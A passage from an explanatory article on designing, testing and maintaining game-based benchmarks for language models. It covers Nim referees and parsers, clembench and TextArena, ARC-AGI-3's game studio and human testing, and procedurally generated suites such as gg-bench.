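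The state consists of the three heap sizes and whose turn it is. At the start there are 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 legal moves, and the game lasts at most 12 turns. In the programming language Python, the rules and a perfect player take only a few lines:

```python
from functools import cache

def legal_moves(heaps):
    return [(i, n) for i in range(len(heaps))
            for n in range(1, heaps[i] + 1)]

def play(heaps, move):
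    i, n = move
    return heaps[:i] + (heaps[i] - n,) + heaps[i + 1:]

@cache
def winning_moves(heaps):
    return [m for m in legal_moves(heaps)
            if not winning_moves(play(heaps, m))]
```

The last function treats a move as winning if it leaves the opponent without a winning move. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5, it returns only one move, which reduces heap A from 3 counters to 1. A player choosing at random would pick this move one time in twelve.

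The prompt gives the rules, the current heaps and the answer format, such as a final line reading "MOVE: B 1". The rules must state that the player who takes the last counter wins, because in another common version of Nim that player loses. The example should not be the perfect first move, "MOVE: A 2", because a model could then play it by copying the example.

The designer must also decide whether to list the legal moves. TextArena's chess game lists them, but *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) removed such lists from some TextArena games so that players had to work out which moves were legal. Either choice is reasonable, but they produce different tests even when the rules of the game are the same.

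The parser looks for the last line in the required format, since a model may mention several moves while reasoning. Its tests are a list of replies with the expected results:

| Reply | Expected result |
|---|---|
| "MOVE: A 2" | Take 2 from A |
| The same line in lower case or bold type | Take 2 from A |
| "MOVE: B 1", then further reasoning, then "MOVE: A 2" | Take 2 from A |
| "MOVE: A 4" | Readable, but illegal |
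| "MOVE: A -2" | Unreadable |
| "I take two from the first heap" | Unreadable |

The log should record unreadable replies separately from illegal moves. If many models produce unreadable replies, the parser or the prompt is probably at fault. Illegal moves are more likely to be the model's own mistakes. Lou and colleagues attribute 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a Kaggle chess competition to illegal moves.

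The referee then needs a rule for bad replies. A simple one is to repeat the prompt once with the reason for the rejection, then end the game as a forfeit if the second reply also fails. The number of retries has a large effect in long games. Suppose 5% of a model's replies are illegal. Without retries, it would complete 81% of games in which it has four turns, but only 12% of those in which it has 42, the average in Game Arena's chess. With one retry per turn, these figures rise to 99% and 90%. This assumes that a second attempt is as likely to be legal as the first, so the benefit is smaller for a model that repeats its mistakes.

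The scorer can count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and also report forfeits separately. It can use the perfect player to calculate how often a model chose a winning move when it had one. This measure is useful even when the opponent is so weak that most models beat it.

### Testing the referee and the parser

A well-known rule gives a second way to find Nim's winning moves, so the code can be checked against it. Each heap size is a sum of different powers of two. For example, 3 is 2 + 1, 4 is 4, and 5 is 4 + 1. The player to move is losing if every power appears an even number of times across the heaps. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the powers 1 and 4 appear twice but 2 appears only once, so the winning move is to reduce the heap of 3 to 1, which removes the 2.

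There are 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 combinations of heap sizes that fit within the starting heaps, and the player to move loses in 18 of them by this rule. An automated test can compare the rule with the search on all 120. If a programmer had accidentally forbidden players to take a whole heap, the two methods would disagree even on positions with a single counter left.

One test of the referee is to have the perfect player move first in 1,000 games against a random player. It must win them all. This would reveal a bug in which the referee switches turns before recording the winner, and so awards every game to the loser. Most games have no such perfect player, but they often have other known facts to test against. Chess, for example, has 20 possible first moves, 400 sequences of two moves and 8,902 of three.

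Tests with ordinary inputs can still miss faults. TextArena's *Create a Game*, a guide for contributors, includes code for a word game called Don't Say It, in which a player loses by writing the opponent's secret word. The code only checks whether the secret word appears anywhere in the message, so if the word were "art", a player who wrote "start" or "party" would lose. A test with words that contain the secret word would catch this fault.

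Parser faults are easy to mistake for weak models. Hakimov and colleagues found that a loosely translated prompt could fail to match the parsing rules. One language model translated the files, another checked them, and native speakers inspected six languages. A few combinations of game and language still had almost no completed episodes, which the researchers attribute to parsing. They also note that in every language at least one model completed 86% or more of its episodes. This is reassuring about the languages as a whole, but a model could reach about 86% even if two of the 14 games were completely broken. Maintainers should therefore check completion for each game separately and read the replies whenever every model fails.

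### How clembench and TextArena are built

clembench and TextArena both separate games from models, but they organise the play differently. In clembench, a program called the game master runs each episode. It prompts each player, checks the reply against the parsing rules and passes the relevant part to the other player. In TextArena, a short loop outside the game does this work. It asks the game whose turn it is and what that player can see, calls the agent and returns the action to the game. Wrappers, pieces of code placed around a game, can change the observation without touching the rules.

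| | clembench | TextArena |
|---|---|---|
| What a contributor writes | Game master, prompt templates, parsing rules, instance generator, scoring rules and a description file | One class with a reset function, a prompt, a check of each move and rules for ending the game |
| Test instances | A fixed set for each benchmark version | Created when a game starts, from a seed if the user gives one |
| Main result | Score from 0 to 100 | Reward for each game; ratings from online matches |
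| Games | 26 listed, 14 of them in version 2.0 | More than 100 by its own count |

Adding a game to TextArena takes less work than adding one to clembench. Don't Say It, for example, takes about 30 lines of code plus a word list. The extra work in clembench makes evaluations repeatable, since everyone who runs version 2.0 uses the same 817 instances. Schlangen and colleagues report that running them takes about six hours for a model with 70 billion parameters on two A100 GPUs. TextArena's online ratings cover a wider range of players. *TextArena* reports 283 models, including 64 that the project hosted itself. However, a model's rating depends on its opponents, who change over time.

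The game counts aren't directly comparable. Lou and colleagues list 145 one- and two-player environments from TextArena, after leaving out nine with free-form dialogue. Many are variants of the same game, including three sizes of Nim and 13 versions of the dice game Pig. Counting each name once leaves 55 games. Variants are useful for adjusting difficulty, but they broaden a suite's coverage much less than new games do.

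clembench's developers have also separated parts that they first built together. They moved scoring out of the game master into its own class, as the change notes from the University of Potsdam record, and in March 2025 they gave the games a repository of their own. Users can now run the games once and calculate the scores later from the saved records.

The clemscore, clembench's main result, shows why this is useful, because it can fall when a model improves. It is the average percentage of episodes that a model completes, multiplied by the average quality of the completed ones and divided by 100. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (2026) explains that a game with no completed episodes has no quality score and is left out of the quality average. Suppose a model completes every episode of one game with a quality of 80 and none of another. Its score is 50 × 80 / 100 = 40. If it then learns to complete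 half the episodes of the second game with a quality of 10, its averages become 75 and 45, and its score falls to about 34. A maintainer could correct this by recalculating all the old scores, without paying for new replies.

clembench and TextArena have outlasted most of their competitors. In mid-2025, Schlangen and colleagues looked at 17 frameworks for testing language models with games and similar tasks, and found that only six had changed their code in the previous three months. One of the others, GameEval, made its last change three weeks after its first. clembench's team has had a university grant. According to the project's home page, it adds new models continuously and new games less often, and the page still describes only seven text games. TextArena's package page records a new game in July 2025 and a release in October 2025, and lists jobs for volunteers, such as writing a program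 to generate boards for its Rush Hour puzzle.

Running many episodes at once also takes some maintenance to keep memory use down. In another framework that runs TextArena's games, each parallel episode used to make its own copy of TextArena's English dictionary, which holds about 430,000 strings and takes up about 38 megabytes. A thousand episodes would have needed about 38 gigabytes for the dictionary alone. According to Mintlify's *TextArenaEnv*, the episodes now share one copy.

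### BIG-bench and the quality of contributed tasks

BIG-bench (2022) is the best-known early attempt to build a suite from contributed tasks. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes it as a "living benchmark" to which anyone could submit a task for review against ten criteria. Its organisers hoped new submissions would keep it from going out of date as quickly as other benchmarks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks, from physics problems to tests of social bias.

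Researchers later worked mainly with BIG-Bench Hard, a much smaller selection of 23 tasks. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the filters used to choose them. One filter removed tasks on which a model had already beaten the average human rater, which doesn't mean the tasks were bad. Others removed tasks with fewer than 103 examples, more than three subtasks, no human baseline, or a scoring method other than multiple choice or exact match. These tasks may have been good individually, but their differences made the full collection awkward to run and compare.

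The selection also had weaknesses. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) points out that eight of the 23 tasks had only two possible answers and another five had at most five. Random guessing would therefore score at least (8 × 50% + 5 × 20%) / 23, or about 22%, on average. The problems were also short, at about 700 characters. BIG-Bench Extra Hard replaced every task with a harder one that tests the same skill, as *ReSyn* (2026) describes, so none of the contributed tasks remained.

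Stricter entry requirements can prevent some of this unevenness. For *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, 142 contributors submitted 400 candidate tasks, from which maintainers chose the final set. Each submission had to include human-written instructions, an environment, a reference solution and a program that checks the result. In a game suite, the equivalent of a reference solution is a scripted player that can finish the game and, if possible, win it.

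Reviewing contributions is a lot of work even with good rules. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes eight months of maintaining more than 70 contributed evaluations. Volunteers worked in five-week groups, with one project manager for every five to ten engineers. They wrote a plan for review before writing any code, then checked each other's work in pairs. Reviewers also read logs to make sure a broken tool wasn't causing the failures, and they had to repeat the manual tests whenever somebody updated an evaluation.

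Contributors also had to show that their version reproduced the published result to within 5%. To save money, they often ran only 10–20% of the questions or spent at most $100. If the true score is 80%, a 10% sample of a 500-question benchmark has a standard error of 5.7 points, so a perfect copy would fall outside a five-point margin more than a third of the time. For games, reviewers can get much stronger evidence at almost no cost by running thousands of episodes between scripted players.

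### What to record so that a result is repeatable

Pinning means recording the exact version of everything that can affect a result, so someone else can run the same test later. For example, *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* gives the code revision of its clembench games, ed39486, and a separate revision for its data.

| What to pin | What to record | What can otherwise go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Game version | Package version and code revision | The rules or the observation change under the same name |
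| Prompt | The full text, including feedback after mistakes | A new wording gives a hint or removes one |
| Parser and referee | Code revision, number of retries, turn limit | More or fewer games end as forfeits |
| Seed | The seed and the instances it produced | An updated generator makes different instances from the same seed |
| Model identifier | Dated model version, provider, temperature, output limit, reasoning setting | The provider replaces the model behind the same name |

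Researchers who use TextArena need to record the version of the package as well as the name of each game. The ending of a name like "TicTacToe-v0" is meant to show the version. According to TextArena's package page, a release in July 2025 simplified the games' states and added default wrappers. These changes can affect what a model sees, but all 145 names in the list that Lou and colleagues published in March 2026 still contain "v0".

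Setting a seed does not always reproduce the same game. TextArena's guide seeds a random number generator that the whole program shares, so if another part of the program draws a random number during the game, the rest of the game can change. Giving each game its own random number generator avoids this. Saving the generated instances is safer, because they stay the same even if the code that generates them changes.

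A seed for the game also doesn't fix the model's replies. Abbas and colleagues found that results often differed from published ones because the original authors hadn't reported settings such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Schlangen and colleagues expect small differences between replies to average out over many instances, but this depends on how many there are. *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good* (2026) reports a clemscore of 13.05 for the small model Qwen3.5-2B in the official run and 11.91 in a local run. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve*, which describes another entry in the same competition, reports a test of 67 episodes. If the local run was the same size, two more completed episodes of average quality would have closed the gap.

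Even a well-documented change to the rules can make old scores misleading. Wordle needs five-letter words, so Hakimov and colleagues dropped it for Chinese. They estimate that this raised the Chinese scores by two to six points compared with languages that kept all 14 games. Removing a hard game from any suite would raise its average in the same way, making comparisons with older averages misleading. Changing the number of retries has a similar effect, as the chess example shows.

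Maintainers should give the suite a new version number after any change that can affect scores, and keep the old results under the old number. A public list of changes helps readers notice when new scores may not be comparable with old ones. Android Developers (2026), for instance, note on their programming benchmark's page that they moved it to a different framework on July 8. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared collection of evaluation results, goes further and never alters a record after accepting it. Contributors correct or retract a result by adding a new entry, and when two sources report different scores for the same model, the collection keeps both.

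## Designing new games by hand

ARC-AGI-3 is probably the best-documented case of a team inventing games to test AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, set up its own game studio to make them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how the studio worked and arrived at the final 135 games.

Each game is a series of puzzle levels on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player presses a key, clicks on a cell or, in some games, undoes the last move. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so players have to discover both. In ls20, one of three games released early in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the player carries a symbol across a map to another object and has to transform it on the way to match that object.

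### From a half-page idea to a finished game

Every game went through four stages. In the specification stage, a developer wrote down the idea and the team reviewed it before anyone wrote code. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, says in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that this document was half a page long and that everybody on the team could criticise it. In the internal stage, the developer built a prototype and colleagues played it. In the external stage, people who had never seen the game tried to finish it, and if too few succeeded, the developer reworked the game. A game that passed reached the final stage, done, and the team could place it in one of the public or private sets. Reviewing the specification first saves effort, since dropping half a page of text wastes far less work than dropping a finished game.

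The studio originally expected each developer to finish one game before starting the next, but developers produced the most when they each had three or four games in progress at different stages, because design, programming, testing and revision all moved at different speeds. For example, if each game needs three days of work over a ten-day period, with the other seven spent waiting for comments and test results, a developer with three games could work nine of the ten days instead of three.

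Developers often found it harder to come up with a game than to program it. A new game had to differ from existing video games and from every game already in the suite, so there was more to avoid as the suite grew. The data company Surge AI helped with early ideas. A team planning a similar suite should expect to reject many ideas and look for people who can design puzzles as well as write code. On its jobs page, ARC Prize asks game developers for strong Python and two years of experience, and also lists puzzle design.

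Kamradt needed eleven developers and found that managing them took much more work than expected. The foundation had to interview them, check their games, let some of them go, and switch to variable pay halfway through.

### Replacing Unity with a small Python engine

The studio began with Unity, a commercial game engine, but found it too heavy and slow for frequent changes. Kamradt says such simple pixel games didn't need it. The team wrote its own engine in Python, aiming for at least 1,000 frames per second.

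Automated tests need this speed, even though people playing a turn-based puzzle don't. If each step takes one frame, a test of a million steps takes about 17 minutes at 1,000 frames per second and more than four and a half hours at 60, a common display speed for games. Running the test once on each of 135 games would take one machine about a day and a half at the higher speed and about 26 days at the lower one.

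The engine also keeps the code for each game short. ARC Prize's *Create ARC-AGI-3 Environment* includes a complete example game of about 120 lines. Its code defines the sprites (the pictures that make up the game), the levels, a function that handles each action and a check for whether the player has won. The player clicks on coloured blocks to remove them, and a level ends when none are left.

### The design rules

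Games must rely only on core knowledge, a term from psychology for basic understanding that people have without special training. It includes knowing that objects persist and collide and that some things move with a purpose, as well as simple geometry and basic physics such as gravity and bouncing. Games can't contain numbers, letters, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, or conventions such as green for "go". Anyone who has played other video games would know what to do with a key, so including one would test experience as well as reasoning. The public sees only a four-character code for each game, because a descriptive name could give away the goal.

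These restrictions don't stop a model from mistaking a new game for a familiar one. Kamradt says that early models often mistook a new game for Battleships or Pac-Man and could not correct the mistake. This is one reason for designers to avoid even a superficial resemblance to known games.

The first level is an easy tutorial that shows the player what the basic actions do, since there are no written instructions. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones are harder because they combine mechanics from earlier levels. The studio considered it a design mistake for a game to only scale up a single mechanic. The block-removing example does this, going from one block on its first level to 64 on its fifth and last, but its purpose is to teach the code. A person should be able to finish a game in about 20 minutes.

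Banning language makes sense for a suite that measures how efficiently a player learns unfamiliar rules. A suite that tests negotiation could not ban language, but it could still use tutorial levels and combine several mechanics.

### Checking that two games are different

The studio also had a practical test of novelty. Developers compared two separate programs, each of which solves one game, with a single program that solves both. If the single program was at least 50% shorter than the other two put together, the games were probably too similar. With L for the length of a program, games A and B fail the test when

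L(A and B) ≤ 0.5 × [L(A) + L(B)]

This test is lenient. Suppose each game takes 200 lines to solve, and 120 of those lines are the same for both. A single program for both games needs the 120 shared lines and 80 more for each game, or 280 in total. This is 30% shorter than two separate programs, but the games still count as different because it is longer than the program for one game alone. They would fail the test only if a 200-line program could solve both.

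If the separate programs have different lengths and are as short as possible, the pair can't fail the test, because the joint program must be at least as long as the longer one, which is already more than half of their combined length. The test therefore catches little more than near-copies, and a threshold of 25% would be more useful for keeping a suite varied. The result also depends on what counts as a solution, because a general search program could solve many small games that seem different to a person.

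### Automated checks

Automated checks ran throughout development. They cost less than human testing, so it makes sense to use them first to find broken or trivial games.

| Check | Problem it can find |
|---|---|
| Random play for up to 50,000 steps | Levels that a player can win by accident |
| Random play for 1,000,000 steps | Levels after the tutorial that luck can solve |
| A further 1,000,000 random steps across all levels | Crashes, invalid frames and inconsistent hidden state |
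| Replay of recorded wins and losses | Code changes that alter the result of a known play |
| Graph of reachable states | Loops, unreachable parts and a high chance of winning at random |

The 50,000-step run would catch the block-removing example, because a wrong click there has no penalty and a random player eventually removes every block. Even if each of the 64 blocks on the last level covered only one cell, a random player would clear the level in about 19,000 clicks on average.

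Under the studio's limit, random play should solve a level at most once in 10,000 tries. A million random steps are not always enough to check this. If each try lasts 100 steps, the run contains 10,000 tries, and a level exactly at the limit would show no wins in 37% of such runs. A 95% chance of seeing at least one win would require about 30,000 tries, or three million steps.

The graph of states can give a more exact answer. It starts from the opening position, follows each possible action and records the position that results. Two positions count as the same only if both the picture and the hidden state match, so different routes to the same position meet at one point in the graph. For a player choosing at random among k actions, the chance of winning from position s is the average of the chances from the positions that follow:

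P(s) = [P(s₁) + P(s₂) + … + P(sₖ)] / k

A won position has a value of 1 and a lost position 0. If the graph is too large to explore completely, counting all unexplored positions as lost gives a lower bound on the chance of winning, and counting them all as won gives an upper bound.

For example, suppose a level has four possible actions per turn and any mistake ends the attempt. If winning takes six correct moves in a row, random play succeeds once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts, which is too often. With seven moves, the chance falls to 1 in 16,384 and the level passes. Giving the player three lives raises it to about 1 in 5,500, so the level fails again. The first level of ls20 has three lives, and random play has a chance of exactly 1 in 355 of winning it. This is 28 times the limit, but the studio accepted some lucky wins on tutorial levels.

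A random player is also a poor proxy for the search programs that people write. In the 2025 preview competition, the winning program learned to predict which actions would change the picture and chose those more often. It completed 18 levels in about 256,000 actions, and ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games were too easy to solve by brute force.

The difference can be very large in games that use clicks. Suppose only 16 of the 4,096 cells respond, and a level requires three particular clicks in a row. A random player succeeds about once in 69 billion tries, but one that has learned which cells respond succeeds once in 4,096. Designers should therefore also run a random player that uses only actions that change the state. The graph already records these actions.

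The preview also exposed practical problems. Players wanted an undo button and a clear list of available actions. The foundation added both, although not every game supports undo. Some programs repeated actions for so long that their recordings grew to tens of gigabytes, so the team planned limits to end such plays early.

At least one flaw remained after launch. One level required players to make an early choice without enough information, and a wrong guess made it impossible to finish in the fewest actions. This mattered because scores depend on the number of actions. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation changed its human baseline partly to reduce the effect of such luck. Designers can use a graph of the game's states to find early choices that permanently lengthen the shortest solution, but a person still has to judge whether players could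 have known which choice was right.

### Testing the games on people

For its previous suite, ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tested hundreds of people at a time, with two to three months between rounds. For ARC-AGI-3, it held small sessions every Monday, Wednesday and Friday at a testing centre in San Francisco, so developers got results within days. In total, 486 members of the public made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, though ARC Prize puts the number of participants at 458.

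Each session lasted 90 minutes. Participants knew which actions were available but not what the games were for, and they had one attempt at each game. They could restart the current level at any time. Staff asked them to finish each game after 20 minutes, and the attempt ended after 30. Participants received a fixed fee of $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. The bonus led a few people to skip difficult games to look for easy ones, and the researchers excluded their sessions.

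Ten people were supposed to try each game, and a game needed at least two independent full solutions to be eligible. The recorded attempts average only seven per candidate game, perhaps partly because attempts of 30 actions or fewer did not count. The public games have between 10 and 54 attempts each.

Two solutions out of ten is a low bar. If a game is within reach of a given share of the public, its chance of passing on the first test is as follows:

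| People who can solve the game | Chance of two or more solutions from ten people |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 40% | 95% |

A game that only one person in ten can solve would therefore pass about a quarter of the time, and could pass on a retest if it failed. The statement "Humans score 100%" in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones by design, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) ended in a full solution.

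Some people probably failed because they gave up early. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than 5.9 minutes, far below the 20-minute limit, while the median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes. Ten people are enough to rule out impossible games, but a good estimate of how many people can solve a game would require testing more people and giving them a stronger reason to persist.

When a game failed, developers looked at where people stopped and watched recordings of their play. The number of solutions alone is a poor guide to what needs fixing. In the public results, for example, the games bp35 and sp80 had only two full solutions each. In bp35, at least ten of 14 players completed six of the nine levels, and four got stuck on the last one. In sp80, seven of 12 players completed no more than two of the six levels. A developer making these games easier would start with the last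 level of bp35 and the early levels of sp80.

### What a hand-made game costs

The foundation has not published the total cost of its games. Participation fees of $115 to $140 for 486 people come to about $56,000 to $68,000, or $410 to $500 for each of the 135 accepted games. This estimate assumes one session per person and leaves out bonuses, staff, the testing centre and the labour of designing the games.

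ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a fee of $12.78 per attempted game, based on $115 per session and about nine games in each. At that rate, 2,893 attempts would cost only $37,000. However, participants averaged six recorded attempts rather than nine, and the foundation paid for whole sessions, so the higher estimate is more realistic.

| Item | Total | Per accepted game |
|---|---|---|
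| Participation fees (estimate) | $56,000–$68,000 | $410–$500 |
| Bonuses, if every recorded attempt had succeeded | $14,500 | $107 |
| One engineer for a year, at an advertised salary | $150,000–$250,000 | $1,100–$1,900 |
| Design and programming by eleven developers | No public figure | No public figure |

The salary comes from ARC Prize's *Game Platform Engineering Lead*, an advertisement for someone to run the game engine and prepare for later suites. It suggests that staff cost much more than test participants, though it isn't a record of what the studio spent on ARC-AGI-3. At a hypothetical $50 an hour, a 40-hour week of a developer's time would cost $2,000, at least four times the fees for an accepted game. The studio also tested about three candidates for every game it kept, so the full cost of an accepted game includes a share of what was spent on rejected ones.

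Prices for training environments, the simulated workplaces and tasks that AI companies buy to train their models, offer a rough comparison. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people about this market for the research group Epoch AI. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though a few cost $20,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, which spreads its cost, but a suite where every game needs new rules can't spread costs this way. Like Kamradt, the interviewees said that managing the people who build tasks and checking their work is harder than finding them.

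Adapting existing games takes much less time. Ying and colleagues had a language model write versions of popular games from the Apple App Store and Steam, and a person then played each version and helped correct it. Each game took about 30 minutes on average, including 4.7 rounds of corrections lasting about two minutes each. They also had 106 people play ten of the 100 games each, for two minutes per game, but used the results to set a human baseline rather than to decide which games to keep. People rated the mechanics' similarity to those of the original games at 85.6 out of 100 on average. Ying and colleagues wanted this similarity because they were sampling games that people already play, but such close copies would break the ARC-AGI-3 rule against resembling existing games.

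## Generating games and test instances by program

Procedural generation means making instances, levels or whole games by program instead of by hand. It costs far less per game than hiring a design studio, but it produces errors that a designer would notice at once, such as a puzzle with no solution or a game that never ends. The more a program can vary its output, the more of that output a maintainer has to check and throw away.

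### New instances of one game

A sliding puzzle is a frame of numbered tiles with one gap, and the player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. The 3×3 puzzle has 9!/2 = 181,440 solvable positions and the 4×4 has 16!/2, or about 10 trillion, so a generator won't run out of new puzzles. The formula divides by two because sliding tiles can never reach half of the arrangements, so a generator that places the tiles at random makes an unsolvable puzzle half the time.

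Making random slides from the solved board of an 8-puzzle guarantees a solvable position, but ten slides can't produce one that takes more than ten moves to solve, and only 706 of the 181,440 solvable positions are that easy. Choosing at random from all solvable positions also gives a narrow range of difficulty, since 56% need between 20 and 24 moves and the hardest need 31. Designers can get a mix of easy, medium and hard puzzles by calculating the shortest solution for each position and picking a fixed number of positions for each solution length.

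Generating new positions stops a model from recalling answers, but all of these positions test much the same skill. A player can fill in the top row and the left column, leave those tiles alone, and solve the smaller remaining board the same way. This method works on every solvable position, so a model that has learned it can solve all 10 trillion 4×4 puzzles without having seen any of them.

For the same reason, extra instances do little to show how well a model plays games in general. Suppose the games in a suite are a sample from a wider family. With G games and m episodes of each, the standard error (SE) of a model's average win rate is given by

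SE² = b²/G + w²/(G × m)

where b is the standard deviation of the win rate between games and w is the typical standard deviation of one result within a game. With b = 30 points and w = 40 points, ten games with 1,000 episodes each give a standard error of 9.5 points. A hundred games with 100 episodes each need the same number of episodes and reduce it to 3.0 points.

Generators can still make the instances of one game harder in a controlled way. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) does this with TextWorld, a program that generates text adventures. TextWorld often places locks and keys at random, so a locked door may not block anything important. The paper adds a step that works out which areas the player can reach from the start, then locks 40% of the doors or containers while keeping the game solvable. It also adds distractors, which make the player's reasoning harder but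 don't affect whether the game can be won.

### New levels and rules in a description language

A game description language is a small programming language for writing game rules. In the Video Game Description Language, a designer lists the objects in a game, what happens when two of them touch and what ends the game, then draws each level as a grid of characters. A shared engine handles everything else. This makes bugs less likely than if each game were written from scratch, but the language can describe only two-dimensional, arcade-style games.

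*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adapted 118 games written in this language for language models. Each game has one file of rules and up to five levels, with 540 levels in total. A translator turns the rules into sentences, for example that a player who touches a key obtains it, and the model receives these with the current grid. Other researchers have written programs that generate new rules and levels in the language. Although *GVGAI-LLM* has "infinite games" in its title, its experiments use the existing collection, so they don't show how many newly generated games would be broken.

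GPT-4o-mini played each of the 540 levels twice and won at least once on only 63. Li, Lin and colleagues used its results to choose six games of varying difficulty, then had nine models play 25 episodes of each. Two of the six are versions of Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get them permanently stuck. Both versions have the same rules and similar grid sizes, but a program generated the levels of one and people designed the levels of the other.

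| Player | Generated levels won | Human-designed levels won |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-r3.2 | 56% | 24% |
| o3-mini | 52% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 4% |
| Best search program | 40% | 0% |

The researchers explain that the human-designed levels need longer plans and make more mistakes irreversible. The size of the score gap is uncertain because there are only five levels of each kind, but every player in the table scored higher on the generated levels. A maintainer who replaced the human-designed levels with generated ones would have seen scores jump without any change in the models. To narrow the gap, a generator could make many candidate levels, solve them by search and keep those with the longest solutions.

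The search programs also help to show whether a game can be won. No language model won any episode of Boulderdash, a game of digging under falling rocks, but a search program that had won an international competition won 56% of its episodes, so impossible levels can't explain all of the models' losses. A search program's failure is much weaker evidence that a level can't be won, since three language models won some of the human-designed Sokoban levels that every search program failed.

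*Octax* (2025), a set of arcade games for training game-playing programs, offers a way to test whether levels meant to be harder actually are. Its developers had a language model write a game and then extend it to make it more difficult. They trained agents on each level, and the agents learned more slowly and scored lower on the harder ones.

### Whole games written by a language model

In gg-bench, Verma and colleagues let a language model invent the rules as well. OpenAI's o1 wrote 1,000 rulebooks for two-player games, producing each one without seeing the others. In one game, Prime Claim, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 25. A prime or composite number adds its value to the player's score, but a composite number also gives the opponent points for its factors. The model then wrote code for each game and a description of the possible actions. All of this cost $1,162, or about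 $9 for each game in the final benchmark.

Verma and colleagues trained the computer players for each game by self-play, in which a program plays against earlier copies of itself and learns from the results. They trained for a million steps and saved a copy every 250,000, which gave four players per game. During a test, the opponent plays out 100 possible continuations before each move.

They then applied four filters, which left 126 games.

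| Filter | Games it removes |
|---|---|
| Keyword | Games with too many possible actions to train on, such as many word games |
| Execution | Code that doesn't start, or that crashes when random players choose from its own list of legal moves |
| Timeout | Games that GPT-4o-mini couldn't finish within 100 moves or an hour and a half, or that often crashed |
| Beatability | Games in which no saved player beat another more than 80% of the time |

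The beatability filter would usually pass a game of pure luck. The researchers compared all six pairs of saved players over six matches each, and a game passed if any player won at least five of its six matches against another. In a game of pure luck without draws, one of the two players would do this in 22% of pairings, and at least one of the six pairs would produce such a result 77% of the time. A second round of 30 matches with the chosen pair would fix this, because the supposedly stronger player would win more than 80% of them by luck only about once in 6,000 tries. Most of the 126 games clearly do involve skill, however, since weak models win far less than half of their episodes.

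To check that the code followed the rules, Verma and colleagues read and played ten of the 126 games. All ten were correct, but with a sample this small, up to about a quarter of the games could still contain errors. They tested variety with Dolos, a program that detects copied code. The median game had a similarity of 0.41 with its closest match among the other games, compared with 0.72 for known plagiarism in a sample collection. The researchers leave comparison with games that people already play to future work.

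Filtering also changed what the benchmark measures. Games about choosing and manipulating numbers rose from 20% of the candidates to 37% of the final set, while combat games fell from 31% to 9%. About 23% of the number games passed the filter, compared with 4% of the combat games. Verma and colleagues suggest that number games are the easiest to program, and that winning and losing are harder to define in combat games. A maintainer who wants a balanced suite should therefore generate more candidates of the types that fail most often.

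In the 2025 results, ordinary models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won between 7% and 10% of their episodes, while the reasoning models o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and o1 won between 31% and 36%. The 95% margin of error for o1 is about ±6 percentage points. If its 3,780 episodes had been independent, the margin would have been ±1.5 points, so most of the uncertainty comes from differences between games. Running more episodes of the same 126 games would barely reduce the margin.

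### Reducing the number of broken games

Giving the language model less to write can reduce failures. In *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a shared template handles the parts every game needs, such as reading actions, counting turns and checking answers. The model writes only the hidden starting state, the rules for answering the player's queries and the text the player sees. The researchers still removed about 70 games by hand at the end because they were ambiguous, badly calibrated or otherwise unsuitable.

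They had already filtered the games for difficulty with GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. This is a sensible way to find games that are too easy or too hard, but it can bias later comparisons. If a maintainer drops the games that one model wins, that model will look weaker on the remaining games than an equally good model that was not used in the filtering. Filtering with several models, as here, reduces this bias, and leaving those models out of the ranking removes it.

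*AutoEnv* (2025) has a language model write a level generator and a checking program along with each game. The pipeline first removes games that crash or hang. It then generates several levels of each remaining game and checks, among other things, that the player can reach the goal. Finally, it tests whether rewards depend on skill rather than chance, which gg-bench's filters don't test reliably.

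*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) reports that writing correct code is much harder for models when a game has hidden information than when players see everything. A mistake can reveal that information to a player without causing a crash, so random play won't expose it. A better test is to change only the opponent's hidden cards and check that the player's view stays the same.

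### Environments that models write for each other

In *Environment Duels*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) used nine models as both authors and players. Each model wrote ten environments, two in each of five areas such as planning and causal diagnosis, and every model played all 90. For each environment, the model that wrote it also supplied a hint, aiming for good players to fail without the hint and pass with it. Each environment is a single piece of Python code with hidden state and a limit of 24 actions.

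The author model first writes a plan, the hint and a private analysis of how a player could win, and then writes the code. A program checks that the environment runs, and the author model reviews it in a fresh session to see whether a player can reach the goal with the information available. If the environment fails the review, the author model goes back to the plan. It can repair each design twice before it has to start again.

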